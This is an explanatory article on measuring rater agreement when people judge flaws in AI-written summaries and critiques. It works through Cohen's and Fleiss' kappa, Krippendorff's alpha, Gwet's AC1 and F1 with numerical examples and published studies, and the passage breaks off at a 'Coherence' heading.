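# Rater agreement as the test of whether a flaw in a summary or essay is real

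## Why do raters decide whether a criticism of a text is right?

Rater agreement is how often people who judge the same item separately give it the same label. Researchers who evaluate AI-written summaries, essays and long answers rely on it because they usually have no other way to decide whether a criticism is correct.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, by Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022), includes a small example. In a short story, a quiet king never seems to give orders and does the work himself. The narrator remembers adventuring with him and thanks him in the closing lines, which reveal that the king is "Minecraft Steve", a character from a video game. The task is to summarize the story's setting. The summary places the story in a medieval kingdom, with a good and active king as the main character. The critique is that the answer should mention that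 the setting is a video game.

A rater reads the passage, the summary and the critique, and says whether the critique is right. In the published case, the answer is yes. If the project can afford it, other raters judge the same three texts without seeing the first answer, and a rule combines the votes into one label. Under majority rule, two yes votes out of three enter the critique in the dataset as correct. Hardly anyone rereads the passage after that, because the dataset's users work from the label.

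A flaw is a defect in a text, such as a false statement, a missing point or an incoherent passage. A critique is a written comment claiming that a particular text has a particular flaw, and it is valid if the text really has that flaw. A rater is a person who marks flaws or judges critiques; many papers say "annotator" or "labeler". Raters can accept an invalid critique or reject a valid one. They may also be answering a slightly different question from the one a reader of the dataset has in mind. The OpenAI labelers had to say whether a critique was both valid and helpful, so they might reject one that was valid but petty.

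### What a program can settle

Some criticisms can be checked without raters. In another example from Saunders and colleagues, the question is 505579 + 900050, the answer given is 1505629, and the critique is that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. A line of code can confirm that the sum is 1405629, so the critique is valid even if every rater disagrees. The team wrote checking programs for this task and three other artificial ones, so it needed no human labels for them.

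Computer code allows much the same thing. If a critique says that a function crashes on an empty list, anyone can run the function on one to check. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) calls a task verifiable when its correctness can be measured against a definitive ground truth, and gives mathematical solutions and executable code as examples.

Tests can mislead, though. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that passing the public tests is necessary for a program to be correct but not sufficient. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which deals with rewards for coding models, adds that a correct program can fail the tests. Passing is therefore necessary only when the tests match the task. Still, a test result is evidence that comes from running the program, and it does not depend on the opinions of the person who runs it.

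A text search can't decide whether the Minecraft critique is right. A program could search the passage for "Minecraft" and the summary for "video game", and report that the summary leaves something out, but every summary does. Someone still has to judge whether this omission is a defect in an answer about the setting, and it could be argued that, from inside the story, the setting simply is a kingdom. Criticisms of essays are even harder to check by searching, since there may be no source passage. If the complaint is that the third paragraph does not support the conclusion, somebody needs to read that paragraph and think about it.

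*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes non-verifiable tasks as inherently subjective and as lacking a definitive reference that anyone could check from outside. For summaries, the missing reference is the better explanation. Whether the passage mentions Minecraft is a matter of fact, but no answer key says which facts a good summary of the setting must contain. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) likewise treats open-ended writing as work for which no programmatic verifier exists. A few criticisms can be checked without raters. For example, one of the OpenAI critiques says that "principals" should be "principles", which can be checked in a dictionary.

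### How votes become a label

Studies combine raters' judgments in different ways. In *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026), three annotators labeled the same 100 pieces of feedback on student essays, and each piece got the label that at least two of them had chosen. *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025) averaged the scores that three or four human arbiters gave to a language model's critiques of an academic article. For *The Critique of Critique* (2024), two postgraduate students did the labeling, and a third reviewed their work and settled disagreements. In *CriticEval* (2024), three to five crowd workers (people hired through an online marketplace) annotated each critique, a supervisor summarized their annotations, and 5% of the results were spot-checked.

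Suppose three raters vote yes, yes and no on whether the Minecraft critique is correct. Its label then depends on how the votes are combined, even though the story and the summary stay the same. A majority rule makes the critique correct. An average makes it two-thirds correct, though it is unclear what that means for a claim about one story. If the rule is unanimity, the critique is dropped. If one person settles disagreements, the label is that person's opinion.

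Whatever the rule, the study then treats the resulting labels as ground truth, meaning the correct answers against which it scores something else. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They use "ground truth" more strictly, for the true value of what the labels are supposed to capture, and note that this value may be unknown or contested. They also observe that nobody would need annotation if the true value were available for every item. In the terminology they report, a majority vote that stands in for the true value is only a "silver label".

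The looser usage can hide the fact that the people who run a study decide which labels count as the truth. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compared two ways of checking summary notes on 522 customer cases, a majority over three passes by human annotators and an automatic judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It treated an expert auditor's labels as the truth, and the automatic judge came closer to them than the human majority did on almost every measure. The study of feedback on student essays, by contrast, scored language models against a majority of three.

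### Reliable raters can be wrong

Reliability is how consistently raters give the same label, while validity is whether the label is true of the text. Three raters who have never heard of Minecraft could read the story of King Steve, picture a king in a castle, and reject the critique because they think there is no video game in the story. They would give the same answer a month later, and so would three other people who don't know the game. The raters would agree perfectly even though their reason is false.

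The case is invented, but Harvey and colleagues warn that annotators may agree because they all misinterpret the concept or all read an ambiguous instruction the same way. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) make a related point in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, drawing on educational testing, where researchers have long studied raters. They write that consistent raters may still be inaccurate if their judgments do not reflect the quality under study.

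Inconsistent labels, on the other hand, are a warning sign. One summary in the OpenAI data concerns a story about a world with an eighth day in the week. The labeler said yes to the critique that the answer "could mention the Transitioners" but no to the critique that it "should mention the Transitioners." The labeler may have found "should" too strong, or may have been tired. Either way, the labels contradict each other on whether leaving out the Transitioners is a flaw.

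Researchers measure the reliability of ratings rather than their validity because they have nothing to compare the ratings with. As Steen explains in his Heidelberg dissertation, *Holistic Evaluation of Text Summarization*, the true quality of the summaries is what a human evaluation is meant to discover. Measuring reliability requires only several ratings of the same items, from which researchers usually calculate a coefficient that corrects for chance agreement. Steen adds that reliability does not imply validity, but a lack of reliability suggests that the measurement is invalid.

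The need to publish also encourages researchers to rely on agreement. Most of the annotation managers Harvey and colleagues interviewed tried to reach high agreement. Some acknowledged that high agreement does not necessarily mean correct labels, but felt they needed it for other people to accept their data. The sample was only ten researchers in North America, but they are probably not unusual in this. Some papers do not distinguish agreement from correctness at all. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), an overview of agreement measures, states that "the consistency of human judgments determines the validity of datasets and evaluations". This claim is too strong, as the example of the three raters who have never heard of Minecraft shows.

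### Finding a flaw and judging a critique

The raters in these examples are given a critique. In another task, raters see only the passage and the summary and write down whatever they think is wrong. Saunders and colleagues collected data for the two tasks separately, using different web interfaces.

The two tasks also lead to different errors. A rater who searches unaided can overlook a flaw. The OpenAI data count a summary as free of flaws if the labeler wrote no critique of it, so a flawed summary read by a tired labeler can get the same record as a perfect one. A rater who judges a critique is shown the alleged flaw, which makes it hard to overlook, but may accept a claim that only sounds right. In *STORYSUMM* (2024), a study of story summaries, raters who saw a model's suggestions accepted some suggested errors that were not real.

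Reviewing an existing answer instead of starting from scratch can raise agreement among annotators. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) cites figures from 1993 on part-of-speech tagging, the job of marking each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Annotators agreed 92.8% of the time when they started from scratch and 96.5% when they reviewed the output of a tagging program, which cut the disagreement roughly in half. The program may have saved them from careless slips, or they may have left the same machine errors uncorrected. Because the agreement figure is compatible with both explanations, three people who each find the same flaw on their own are better evidence that it is real than three people who agree with the same critique.

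In *Digital Socrates* (2023), which evaluates critiques of explanations, crowd workers named the flaws they saw and scored the explanation before reading the model's critique and rating it from 0 to 3. This order keeps the critique from influencing which flaws the workers name. It may also bias their ratings, since workers who have just listed some flaws could mark down a critique that names different ones. In *UniSumEval* (2024), workers agreed or disagreed with a machine's verdict on whether a summary sentence was factually correct. The researchers mixed in sentences they knew to be wrong and rejected the submissions of workers who failed on them. This check catches workers who click without reading, but not careful workers who share a misunderstanding.

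### What the labels are for

Researchers use the labels to score summarizers, and the ranking can depend on how they account for differences between raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalyzed 15 trained raters' scores for news summaries on seven-point scales. The model T5 ranked highest among the models on plain averages. After they corrected statistically for raters who were harsh or lenient, or who used the scale in unusual ways, two models trained on human feedback ranked highest, above even the human-written summaries.

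Researchers also use the labels to score automatic evaluators, programs that grade texts in place of people. *UniSumEval* collected human annotations of 2,025 summaries, at a cost of more than $30,000, and measured how closely such programs match the human scores. In this kind of comparison, an evaluator loses points for catching a flaw the raters missed.

The labels also train and test critique assistants, which are language models that write critiques to help human raters judge a text. The training data for the OpenAI assistant included 41,724 human judgments of critiques of summaries. Developers want such assistants because people miss flaws in fluent text. When writers deliberately put a hard-to-detect flaw into a summary, labelers working alone found it 27% of the time. Developers also train language models on people's judgments, so a model can score well despite a flaw that its raters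 miss. *Aligning Autoresearch* argues more generally that a reward is limited by the raters behind it, and that non-expert preferences cannot certify expert quality.

Raters then also vote on the assistant's critiques, and their votes decide which ones count as correct. If two of three raters say that the summary of the King Steve story has a flaw, what does their vote show about the summary?

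## How is agreement measured, and what does the number hide?

Suppose two raters separately read the same 100 summary sentences and either flag each one as flawed or clear it. They flag the same 40 sentences and clear the same 40. They disagree on the other 20, with each rater flagging ten that the other clears.

| | B flags | B clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| A clears | 10 | 40 | 50 |
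| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The raters give the same label to 80 of the 100 sentences, so their raw agreement is 0.80. But chance alone produces a lot of agreement. Two people who flipped coins instead of reading would agree on about half of the sentences.

Artstein and Poesio (2008) give two reasons in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* why raw agreement figures from different studies can't be compared. The first is that chance agreement depends on the number of labels. With three equally likely labels, random raters agree on only a third of the items. The second is that chance agreement rises when one label dominates. If 95% of items carry the same label, two people who label at random in those proportions will agree 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% would be worse than chance.

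### Subtracting chance

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960, is for two raters who both label every item. It compares the observed agreement, $A_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $A_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance that the raters reached, and the denominator is the most they could have reached. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value. $A_e$ is the product of the two raters' flagging rates plus the product of their clearing rates. Each rater above flags half of the sentences, so $A_e$ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

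Kappa defines chance agreement as the agreement expected if each rater flagged items at random, but at their own usual rate. An older coefficient, Scott's pi, uses one pooled rate for both raters. The two values are usually close. In an example from Artstein and Poesio with raw agreement of 0.70, kappa is 0.348 and pi is 0.341. They explain the difference with two stock analysts, one who tends to say "buy" and one who tends to say "sell". These two agree less often than like-minded analysts would, but their advice deserves more confidence when they do agree. Artstein and Poesio recommend the pooled rate for judging whether other raters would reproduce the labels.

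Fleiss' kappa extends the pooled version to three or more raters when every item has the same number of labels. Despite its name, it generalizes Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa. The formula has the same form, but $A_o$ is now the share of rater pairs that agree, averaged over the items. The three votes on the King Steve critique (yes, yes and no) make three pairs, of which one agrees, so that item scores one-third. $A_e$ is the sum of the squared shares of each label among all the votes. If three raters were unanimous on 70 critiques out of 100 and split on 30, $A_o$ would be 0.70 + 0.30 × 1/3 = 0.80. If yes and no votes were equally common overall, $A_e$ would be 0.50 and Fleiss' kappa would again be 0.60.

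Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, with missing labels, and with labels that can be more or less far apart. Its formula uses disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average distance between labels that raters gave to the same item, and $D_e$ is the average distance between labels paired without regard to the item. The researcher chooses how to measure distance. For flag-or-clear labels, the distance is 0 if two labels match and 1 if they don't, which makes alpha almost identical to Fleiss' kappa. For scores on a five-point scale, it is often the squared difference, so a 4 and a 5 are 1 apart, and a 1 and a 5 are 16 apart.

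These figures mean little unless the raters worked separately. Artstein and Poesio point out that if raters discussed the hard sentences first, their labels can't be used to measure whether other people would arrive at the same ones.

### Is 0.60 a good result?

Many papers describe their level of agreement with a word, usually from the scale in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). The scale labels a kappa below 0 "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists had classified patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis.

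Researchers in computational linguistics more often follow a stricter convention from Krippendorff's work on content analysis. Agreement above 0.80 counts as good reliability, and agreement between 0.67 and 0.80 supports tentative conclusions. A kappa of 0.60, "moderate" under the looser convention, is too low here for even a tentative conclusion. Krippendorff later described 0.80 as a pretty low standard. After reviewing a decade of practice, Artstein and Poesio call the choice of an adequate level "little more than a black art".

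*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a statistics page from the University of York, says that what counts as good agreement depends on what the ratings are for. A developer comparing two summarizers over thousands of sentences can tolerate more noise than a teacher who has to tell one student that a paragraph is incoherent.

### When flaws are rare

Many flaws occur in far fewer than half of sentences. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021), crowd workers rated news summaries for repetition on a seven-point scale, and most ratings were a 7, meaning no repetition.

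Now suppose both raters flag 2 sentences, both clear 88, and each rater alone flags 5 of the other 10. Raw agreement rises to 0.90. Each rater now flags 7 sentences and clears 93, so $A_e$ is 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93, or about 0.87. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23, which is less than half its previous value even though the raters disagree on half as many sentences.

Kappa is low here because two raters who each flagged 7% of the 100 sentences at random would already agree on about 87 of them. These two raters agreed on 90, only three more than expected by chance, out of a possible 13. Artstein and Poesio show that when a label is rare and both raters use it equally often, kappa is close to the share of one rater's flags that the other confirms. That share is 2 out of 7, or 0.29, and subtracting a small correction (5/93) gives a kappa of 0.23. The 88 sentences that both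 raters cleared hardly affect the result. When flaws were common, each rater confirmed 40 of the other's 50 flags.

Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high. Statisticians have argued about this since at least 1990, when Feinstein and Cicchetti called it a paradox. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls the combination "highly contradictory". Even then, the labels may be mostly right. Artstein and Poesio calculate that if 95% of items belong to one category, two raters who label at random in that proportion will both choose the correct label for at least 85.7% of the items.

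They nevertheless defend the low kappa, because reliable raters must be able to tell the categories apart, and people can agree very often without doing so. If rater B were replaced by someone who cleared every sentence without reading any, rater A would still flag 7. The two would agree on 93 sentences, more than when both raters read them, but their kappa would be exactly 0.

Other statisticians prefer Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For two labels, that estimate is twice the product of the overall flagging and clearing rates, so it can't exceed 0.5 and shrinks as flaws become rarer. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, favor AC1 over kappa, using the example of three evaluators' judgments of 57 clinical trials. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*,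 one pair of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 but an AC1 of 0.757. Landis and Koch's scale labels these values "moderate" and "substantial", though the radiology review warns against applying the scale to AC1.

A simpler alternative is to leave out the items that both raters cleared. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, a comparison of kappa-like statistics, discusses the F1 score as a measure of agreement:

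$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{2a + b + c}$$

Here $a$ is the number of items both raters flag, and $b$ and $c$ are the numbers that only one of them flags. The four measures give quite different pictures of the same raters:

| | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws common (both flag 40, both clear 40) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Flaws rare (both flag 2, both clear 88) | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
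| Flaws rare, B clears everything unread | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.00 |

The last row shows a serious problem with using AC1 to learn whether raters can find flaws, because a rater who reads nothing raises AC1 from 0.89 to 0.92. Kappa and F1 both expose that rater, but F1 does not correct for chance, so two people who flag sentences by coin flip would score about 0.5.

Kappa is also unstable when flaws are rare. If the raters had agreed on two more flaws among the 100 sentences, one that only the first rater flagged and one that only the second did, kappa would have risen from 0.23 ("fair") to 0.46 ("moderate"). A study of rare flaws should therefore report a confidence interval and, better still, the four counts, from which a reader can calculate any of these coefficients.

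### Whole texts, sentences and claims

The result also depends on what counts as one item. Say two raters read a ten-sentence summary, and rater A flags only the third sentence while rater B flags only the seventh. They agree completely if the item is the whole summary, because both have called it flawed. If the item is the sentence, they have no flaw in common and agree only on the eight sentences that neither flagged, so kappa is slightly negative.

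In *SNAC*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) studied coherence in machine-written summaries of books and films. When three crowd workers rated whole summaries on a five-point scale, agreement (alpha) was 0.19. When crowd workers marked individual errors, and the researchers used those marks to label text as coherent or incoherent, alpha was 0.59 for sentences and 0.69 for segments of a few sentences. *LongEval*, another study of long summaries, also found more consistent ratings on small units.

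The smaller unit explains only part of the rise from 0.19. The scale also changed from five points to two labels, and the workers who marked errors had passed a qualification task and received feedback comparing their marks with experts' marks. The 0.59 and 0.69 figures, however, both come from the same marks. A segment counts as incoherent if it contains at least one error, so two workers who mark different sentences in it still agree about the segment.

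Agreement among the experts in this study was 0.77 on sentences and 0.90 on segments, but the experts were three of the paper's authors. Artstein and Poesio caution that long-term collaborators may agree because they know the purpose of the research, not because the written instructions are clear.

Researchers can also split sentences into claims. "A good king rules a medieval kingdom" makes at least two, one about the king's character and one about the setting, and a flag on the whole sentence does not show which is wrong. Someone has to list the claims before rating begins, because raters who split the sentence differently have no common items to compare.

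Changing the unit also changes how common the flagged label is, which affects kappa. Artstein and Poesio illustrate this with two annotators who mark boundaries in a text of 50 utterances. When they divide it into a few broad segments, they disagree on 2 utterances and the coefficient is 0.65. When they divide it into many small units, they disagree on 6 utterances, but the coefficient is higher, at 0.75, because boundaries are no longer rare.

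At the other extreme, an item can be a summarizer's average score. Steen and Markert found an alpha of only 0.18 to 0.43 on individual summaries. But when they repeatedly split the ratings into two halves that shared no raters or documents, the summarizers' average scores in the two halves had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98. A study can therefore rank summarizers consistently even though its raters often disagree about individual summaries. That helps people who build summarizers, but it doesn't help settle whether the summary of the King Steve story has a flaw.

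### Marked spans

Some studies let raters highlight the exact words they object to. Suppose the sentence is "A good king rules a medieval kingdom". Rater A marks "medieval kingdom" and rater B marks "rules a medieval kingdom". Their agreement is 0 under a rule that requires identical spans and 1 under a rule that accepts any overlap.

Most methods give partial credit for overlapping spans. The Jaccard index divides the number of words both raters marked by the number either marked, which gives 2 / 4 = 0.50. The Dice index doubles the number of shared words and divides by the sum of the two spans' lengths, which gives 4 / 6 = 0.67. Krippendorff proposed a version of alpha for spans that measures disagreement by squaring the length of each stretch where one span extends past the other. B's span extends two words to the left of A's, so the disagreement is 4. If A had marked nothing, the disagreement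 would be the square of the length of B's whole span, or 16.

Goyal and colleagues found that small differences in where spans began and ended lowered agreement considerably. For one type of error, a reference to something the summary has not mentioned, the experts' alpha was 0.25. It rose to 0.39 when the researchers widened overlapping spans to cover the same words, although the experts had not changed their judgments of the summaries.

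Unmarked text is harder to deal with because a rater who highlights one phrase has not listed all the places that were fine, so there is no natural count of "no flaw here". Researchers can treat every unmarked word as judged fine. If two raters then each mark 10 words of a 500-word summary, and 5 of those words are the same, raw agreement is 98%, although each rater confirmed only half of the other's marks. Kappa on the same words is 0.49, almost the same as the F1 of 0.50, which doesn't require a count of unmarked words.

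Goyal and colleagues also report the share of marked words that at least two raters marked. This measure avoids the problem of unmarked text, but it does not correct for chance, and it tends to rise with the number of raters. They also found that an earlier study of errors in machine-written text, by Dou and colleagues, had reported uncorrected agreement as Krippendorff's alpha. When Goyal and colleagues recalculated alpha with the correction, for three randomly chosen annotators, it averaged 0.14.

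A single coefficient can also hide large differences between types of flaw. In *SNAC*, the experts' agreement had an alpha of 0.91 for characters who appear without an introduction and 0.18 for inconsistencies. Artstein, in a later chapter on agreement, warns that a global coefficient may hide differences between items, labels and annotators, and recommends using agreement studies to explore the data, not just to accept or reject a rating scheme.

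Omissions don't fit into this system because raters have no words to highlight. The King Steve summary leaves out the video game. One rater might mark the sentence about the medieval kingdom, another might mark the end of the summary, and a third might mark nothing, even if all three noticed the same omission.

### When raters write critiques

Free text lets raters describe an omission, but it makes their answers harder to compare. Suppose one rater writes that the summary should mention the video game, and another writes that it takes the medieval kingdom literally. They may be describing the same flaw or two different ones, since a summary could mention the game and still describe the kingdom as a historical place. Someone has to decide whether the answers match before using any formula to calculate agreement.

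Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022), in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, study how to extend alpha to such answers. Their free-text examples are translations, which can be compared automatically by shared wording. They warn that a poorly chosen distance measure adds noise and makes agreement look lower than it is. A low alpha may therefore come from the distance measure rather than from disagreement among the raters.

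Shared wording is a worse measure of agreement for critiques than for translations. Two translations of a sentence should use similar words, but two people can describe the same flaw with hardly a word in common. Critiques with similar wording can also get different verdicts. The OpenAI labeler accepted one of the two critiques about the Transitioners and rejected the other, though they used almost the same words.

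Raters may also write different numbers of critiques. Braylan and colleagues describe a general method for comparing such lists. It finds the closest match in rater B's list for each item in rater A's, averages those distances, does the same in the other direction, and averages the two results. If A writes three critiques and B writes one that exactly matches one of them, A's distances are 0, 1 and 1 (assuming that A's other two have nothing in common with B's). B's only distance is 0. The averages are 2/3 and 0, so the final distance is 1/3.

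The 0s and 1s come from somebody's judgment of whether two critiques name the same flaw. This judgment is itself a rating, and it can change the result greatly. Suppose two raters write four critiques each. A strict reader finds one matching pair, for an F1 of 2 / 8 = 0.25, and a generous reader of the same critiques finds three, for an F1 of 6 / 8 = 0.75. To know which figure to trust, the researchers would have to measure how well several people agree when they match the critiques separately. If a language model does the matching, its decisions need checking in the same way.

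A fixed list of flaw types avoids some of this work, because raters choose a label instead of writing a comment. But the people who write the list must decide in advance which complaints belong together. Two raters who choose "missing information" for the same summary may also be thinking of different information.

### Whether the shared label is true

All of these formulas use only the raters' labels, so they can't show whether the labels are correct. If an infallible reader later showed that the 40 sentences both raters flagged were sound and the 40 they both cleared were flawed, kappa would still be 0.60. Statistical models can estimate each rater's accuracy from patterns in the labels, but only with further assumptions about how the raters make mistakes.

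Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, put 200 crowd workers through a qualification task and a long rating task to find people who would agree about summaries, and ended up with 12. On the long task, the best-matched pair of workers had a kappa of 0.55, while three researchers who did the same task reached only 0.268. By the usual standard, the workers were the better raters. But their judgments were a disappointing match for experts' judgments on a subset of the data, and the team concluded that the workers needed more training in correctness. The experts may have been wrong in some of the cases where the two groups differed.

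A flaw can also be real when only one rater notices it. One of the summaries in *SNAC* says that a character named Bathsheba "decides to manage the farm on her own", although it has never mentioned that she has a farm. Only one crowd worker marked this as an error. Goyal and colleagues judged that it met their definition of an error, and they found that errors marked by only one worker were usually real. They therefore kept every worker's marks in the dataset instead of using a majority vote, which would have excluded the error about the farm.

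## How much do raters agree about flaws in summaries?

Researchers have mostly measured agreement about faithfulness, meaning that a summary neither contradicts its source nor adds anything the source does not support. They have done less work on missing content and coherence. Published agreement figures range from about zero to 0.90 or higher, and much of that spread comes from differences in what the raters had to do.

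### Statements the source does not support

In *FEQA*, Durmus, He and Diab (2020) asked crowd workers about single sentences from machine-written news summaries. In a pilot, the workers often disagreed about incoherent sentences, such as "Chelsea beat Chelsea 5-3 in the Premier League on Saturday." A club can't beat itself, so one reader may call the sentence false and another may say it makes no claim at all. The researchers therefore split the question into steps, first asking five workers whether a sentence made sense, without showing them the article. Workers then compared the sentence with the article only if at least four of the five had said it made sense.

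Durmus and colleagues measured agreement as the share of workers who voted with the majority. Agreement on faithfulness was 76% to 77% for three models trained on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and 95% for a fourth. It was only 70% to 72% on XSum, a collection of BBC articles whose one-sentence summaries heavily rephrase the source. They took this as a sign that people, too, find errors harder to catch when a summary copies less.

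The XSum figures overstate how much the workers agreed, because with five voters the majority always has at least 60% of the votes. For two of the three XSum models, workers called sentences faithful about 40% of the time. If five people did this at random at that rate, an average of 70% of their votes would fall in the majority. The workers' agreement on the faithfulness of individual XSum sentences was therefore about what chance would produce, assuming that five workers judged each sentence for faithfulness, as they did for sense. Their agreement on whether a sentence made sense was further above chance. For the same two models, 81% and 85% of those votes were in the majority, compared with 72% and 75% expected by chance.

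Even so, the faithfulness votes did differ between systems. About 61% of votes on sentences from the third XSum model were "faithful", compared with about 40% for the other two.

### Whole summaries and single clauses

*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed how researchers evaluate long summaries. It covered 162 papers, published between June 2018 and September 2022, that worked with summaries averaging at least 150 words. About 73% of the papers included no human evaluation of long summaries. Of the 44 that did, 33 used several raters per summary, but only 12 reported how well the raters agreed. Nine described their instructions or interface, and two released the raw ratings. For most of these evaluations, then, outsiders can't find out whether the raters saw the same flaws.

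Raters judged the whole summary at once in 37 of the 44 papers and judged smaller units in only six. Krishna and colleagues tested whether this matters by collecting both kinds of judgment on the same 120 summaries. Some covered science fiction stories of about 5,000 words, and the others covered biomedical articles. Three raters scored each whole summary for faithfulness, from 1 to 100 for the stories and on a five-point scale for the articles. Three other freelancers per summary judged whether the source supported each clause. Each freelancer's score for a summary was the percentage of its clauses they accepted.

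The researchers measured how much raters' scores for the same summary varied, using the standard deviation on a 100-point scale. For the stories, it fell from 18.5 when raters scored whole summaries to 6.8 when they judged individual clauses. For the biomedical articles, it fell from 11.8 to 7.3, or from 11.7 to 9.3 when the researchers stopped the models from copying long phrases. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order, but the clause method gave narrower confidence intervals.

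These numbers make the gain look somewhat larger than it is, because two raters who each reject three clauses of a summary give it the same score even if they reject different ones. Averaging many yes-or-no answers also reduces the effect of individual mistakes that would show up in a single score.

Agreement on the clauses themselves is a better test. Fleiss' kappa was 0.74 for the stories, where all three raters agreed on 82% of the clauses, and 0.53 for the biomedical articles, where all three agreed on 74%. By the stricter convention from content analysis, only the first value is high enough to support tentative conclusions. Part of the difference comes from how often raters used each label. A version of kappa that always sets chance agreement at 50% gives 0.76 and 0.65, so the biomedical raters must have used one of the two labels more often than the other.

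Krishna and colleagues also tested candidate raters on whether they could tell which clauses a story supported. They took clauses from summaries of the stories and altered half of them, by swapping a name or adding a negation, then checked by hand that the story did not support the altered version. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, got 62% right, when guessing would get 50%, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.15. These workers were experienced, since the researchers had admitted only those with Amazon's "Master's qualification" and an approval rating of at least 90%. Freelancers with professional writing experience, hired through Upwork, got 90% right, with a kappa of 0.71.

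The test is unusual because the researchers knew which clauses were wrong, so they could measure accuracy as well as agreement. Both were low for the Mechanical Turk workers, which is expected because people who are each right only 62% of the time can't agree much unless they make the same mistakes. But an inserted negation is a fairly obvious error, and someone who catches it reliably may still miss a subtler distortion.

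### Summaries that mislead with true sentences

An extractive summary can mislead readers even though it copies sentences or parts of sentences from the source. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) reports a check of 1,600 such summaries of news articles. Over about three months, four people with a background in language processing, including two of the paper's authors, found at least one problem in 30% of the summaries. One summary of an article about Mount Everest put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", which wrongly suggests that they died cleaning up trash. In the article, they died trying to reach the top.

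Two people labeled each summary separately. They then met to settle their differences about errors in pronouns and connecting words, on the grounds that these leave little room for opinion. For example, a summary might start with "That's why" when no reason comes before it.

Zhang and colleagues considered a further category, "other misleading information", more subjective, so the annotators handled it differently. If one annotator said yes and the other no, the one who said no looked again after seeing the other's answer, but could keep the original label. After this second look, at least one annotator called 149 summaries misleading, but both did so for only 79 of them. One of the 79 could lead a reader to think that a team of football players and wrestlers had won a steak-eating contest.

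Raw agreement in this category was about 96%, because both annotators cleared nearly all the other summaries. The 53% overlap on flagged summaries is more informative, though probably too high, since the second look could only change a no to a yes. Two careful people can agree on every fact in the article and still disagree about whether a summary leaves the wrong impression, because that depends on what a reader would infer from it.

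### Missing content

Before raters can agree that an omission is a flaw, someone has to decide what the summary should contain. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) use a reference summary as the standard. They break it into Atomic Content Units, each a short statement of one fact, and ask raters whether each fact appears in the summary being tested.

One of the reference summaries describes a football match and includes the sentence "Arsenal goalkeeper clattered Oscar inside the box." This sentence yields four units: David Ospina clattered Oscar, Ospina plays for Arsenal, Ospina is a goalkeeper, and the clash occurred inside the box. The whole reference has nine units. A summary by a model called BRIO contained seven of them, so it scored 7/9, or 0.78. GPT-3's summary contained three and scored 0.33.

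Liu and colleagues wrote all the units themselves, which took about 150 hours. Crowd workers who had passed a qualification test then matched the units to the summaries, with three workers per summary on the test sets. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75 for individual units and 0.76 for the resulting summary scores, on news articles and messenger-style conversations. These values are high for crowd workers. Liu and colleagues compare them with 0.49 for the crowd workers in SummEval, an older collection of ratings of news summaries, but those workers had a different and vaguer task.

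Even these narrow questions need some judgment. The GPT-3 summary never names Ospina and only mentions a collision with "the opposing goalkeeper". In the published labels, the summary gets credit for the fact that Ospina clashed with Oscar, but not that Ospina is a goalkeeper. It is hard to see how a reader could find the first fact in the summary and not the second.

An alpha of 0.75 therefore shows that crowd workers can agree on whether a given fact is present, but not that they would agree on which facts belong in a good summary, because the unit writers had already chosen those from the reference summary. Suppose the reference summary of the King Steve story also describes a medieval kingdom and leaves out the video game. No unit would mention the game, and a summary that omitted it could still get full marks. The basic score also doesn't fall when a summary adds something false, since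 it only counts the units that are present.

Liu and colleagues also collected ratings without a reference, and these had almost no correlation with the reference-based ratings. The ratings without a reference followed the raters' general preferences, which the researchers measured separately without showing the article and which strongly favored longer summaries. Reference-based scoring avoids this bias, but only by relying on whoever wrote the reference. A high alpha for one method therefore doesn't mean that raters agree when using the other.

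### Coherence

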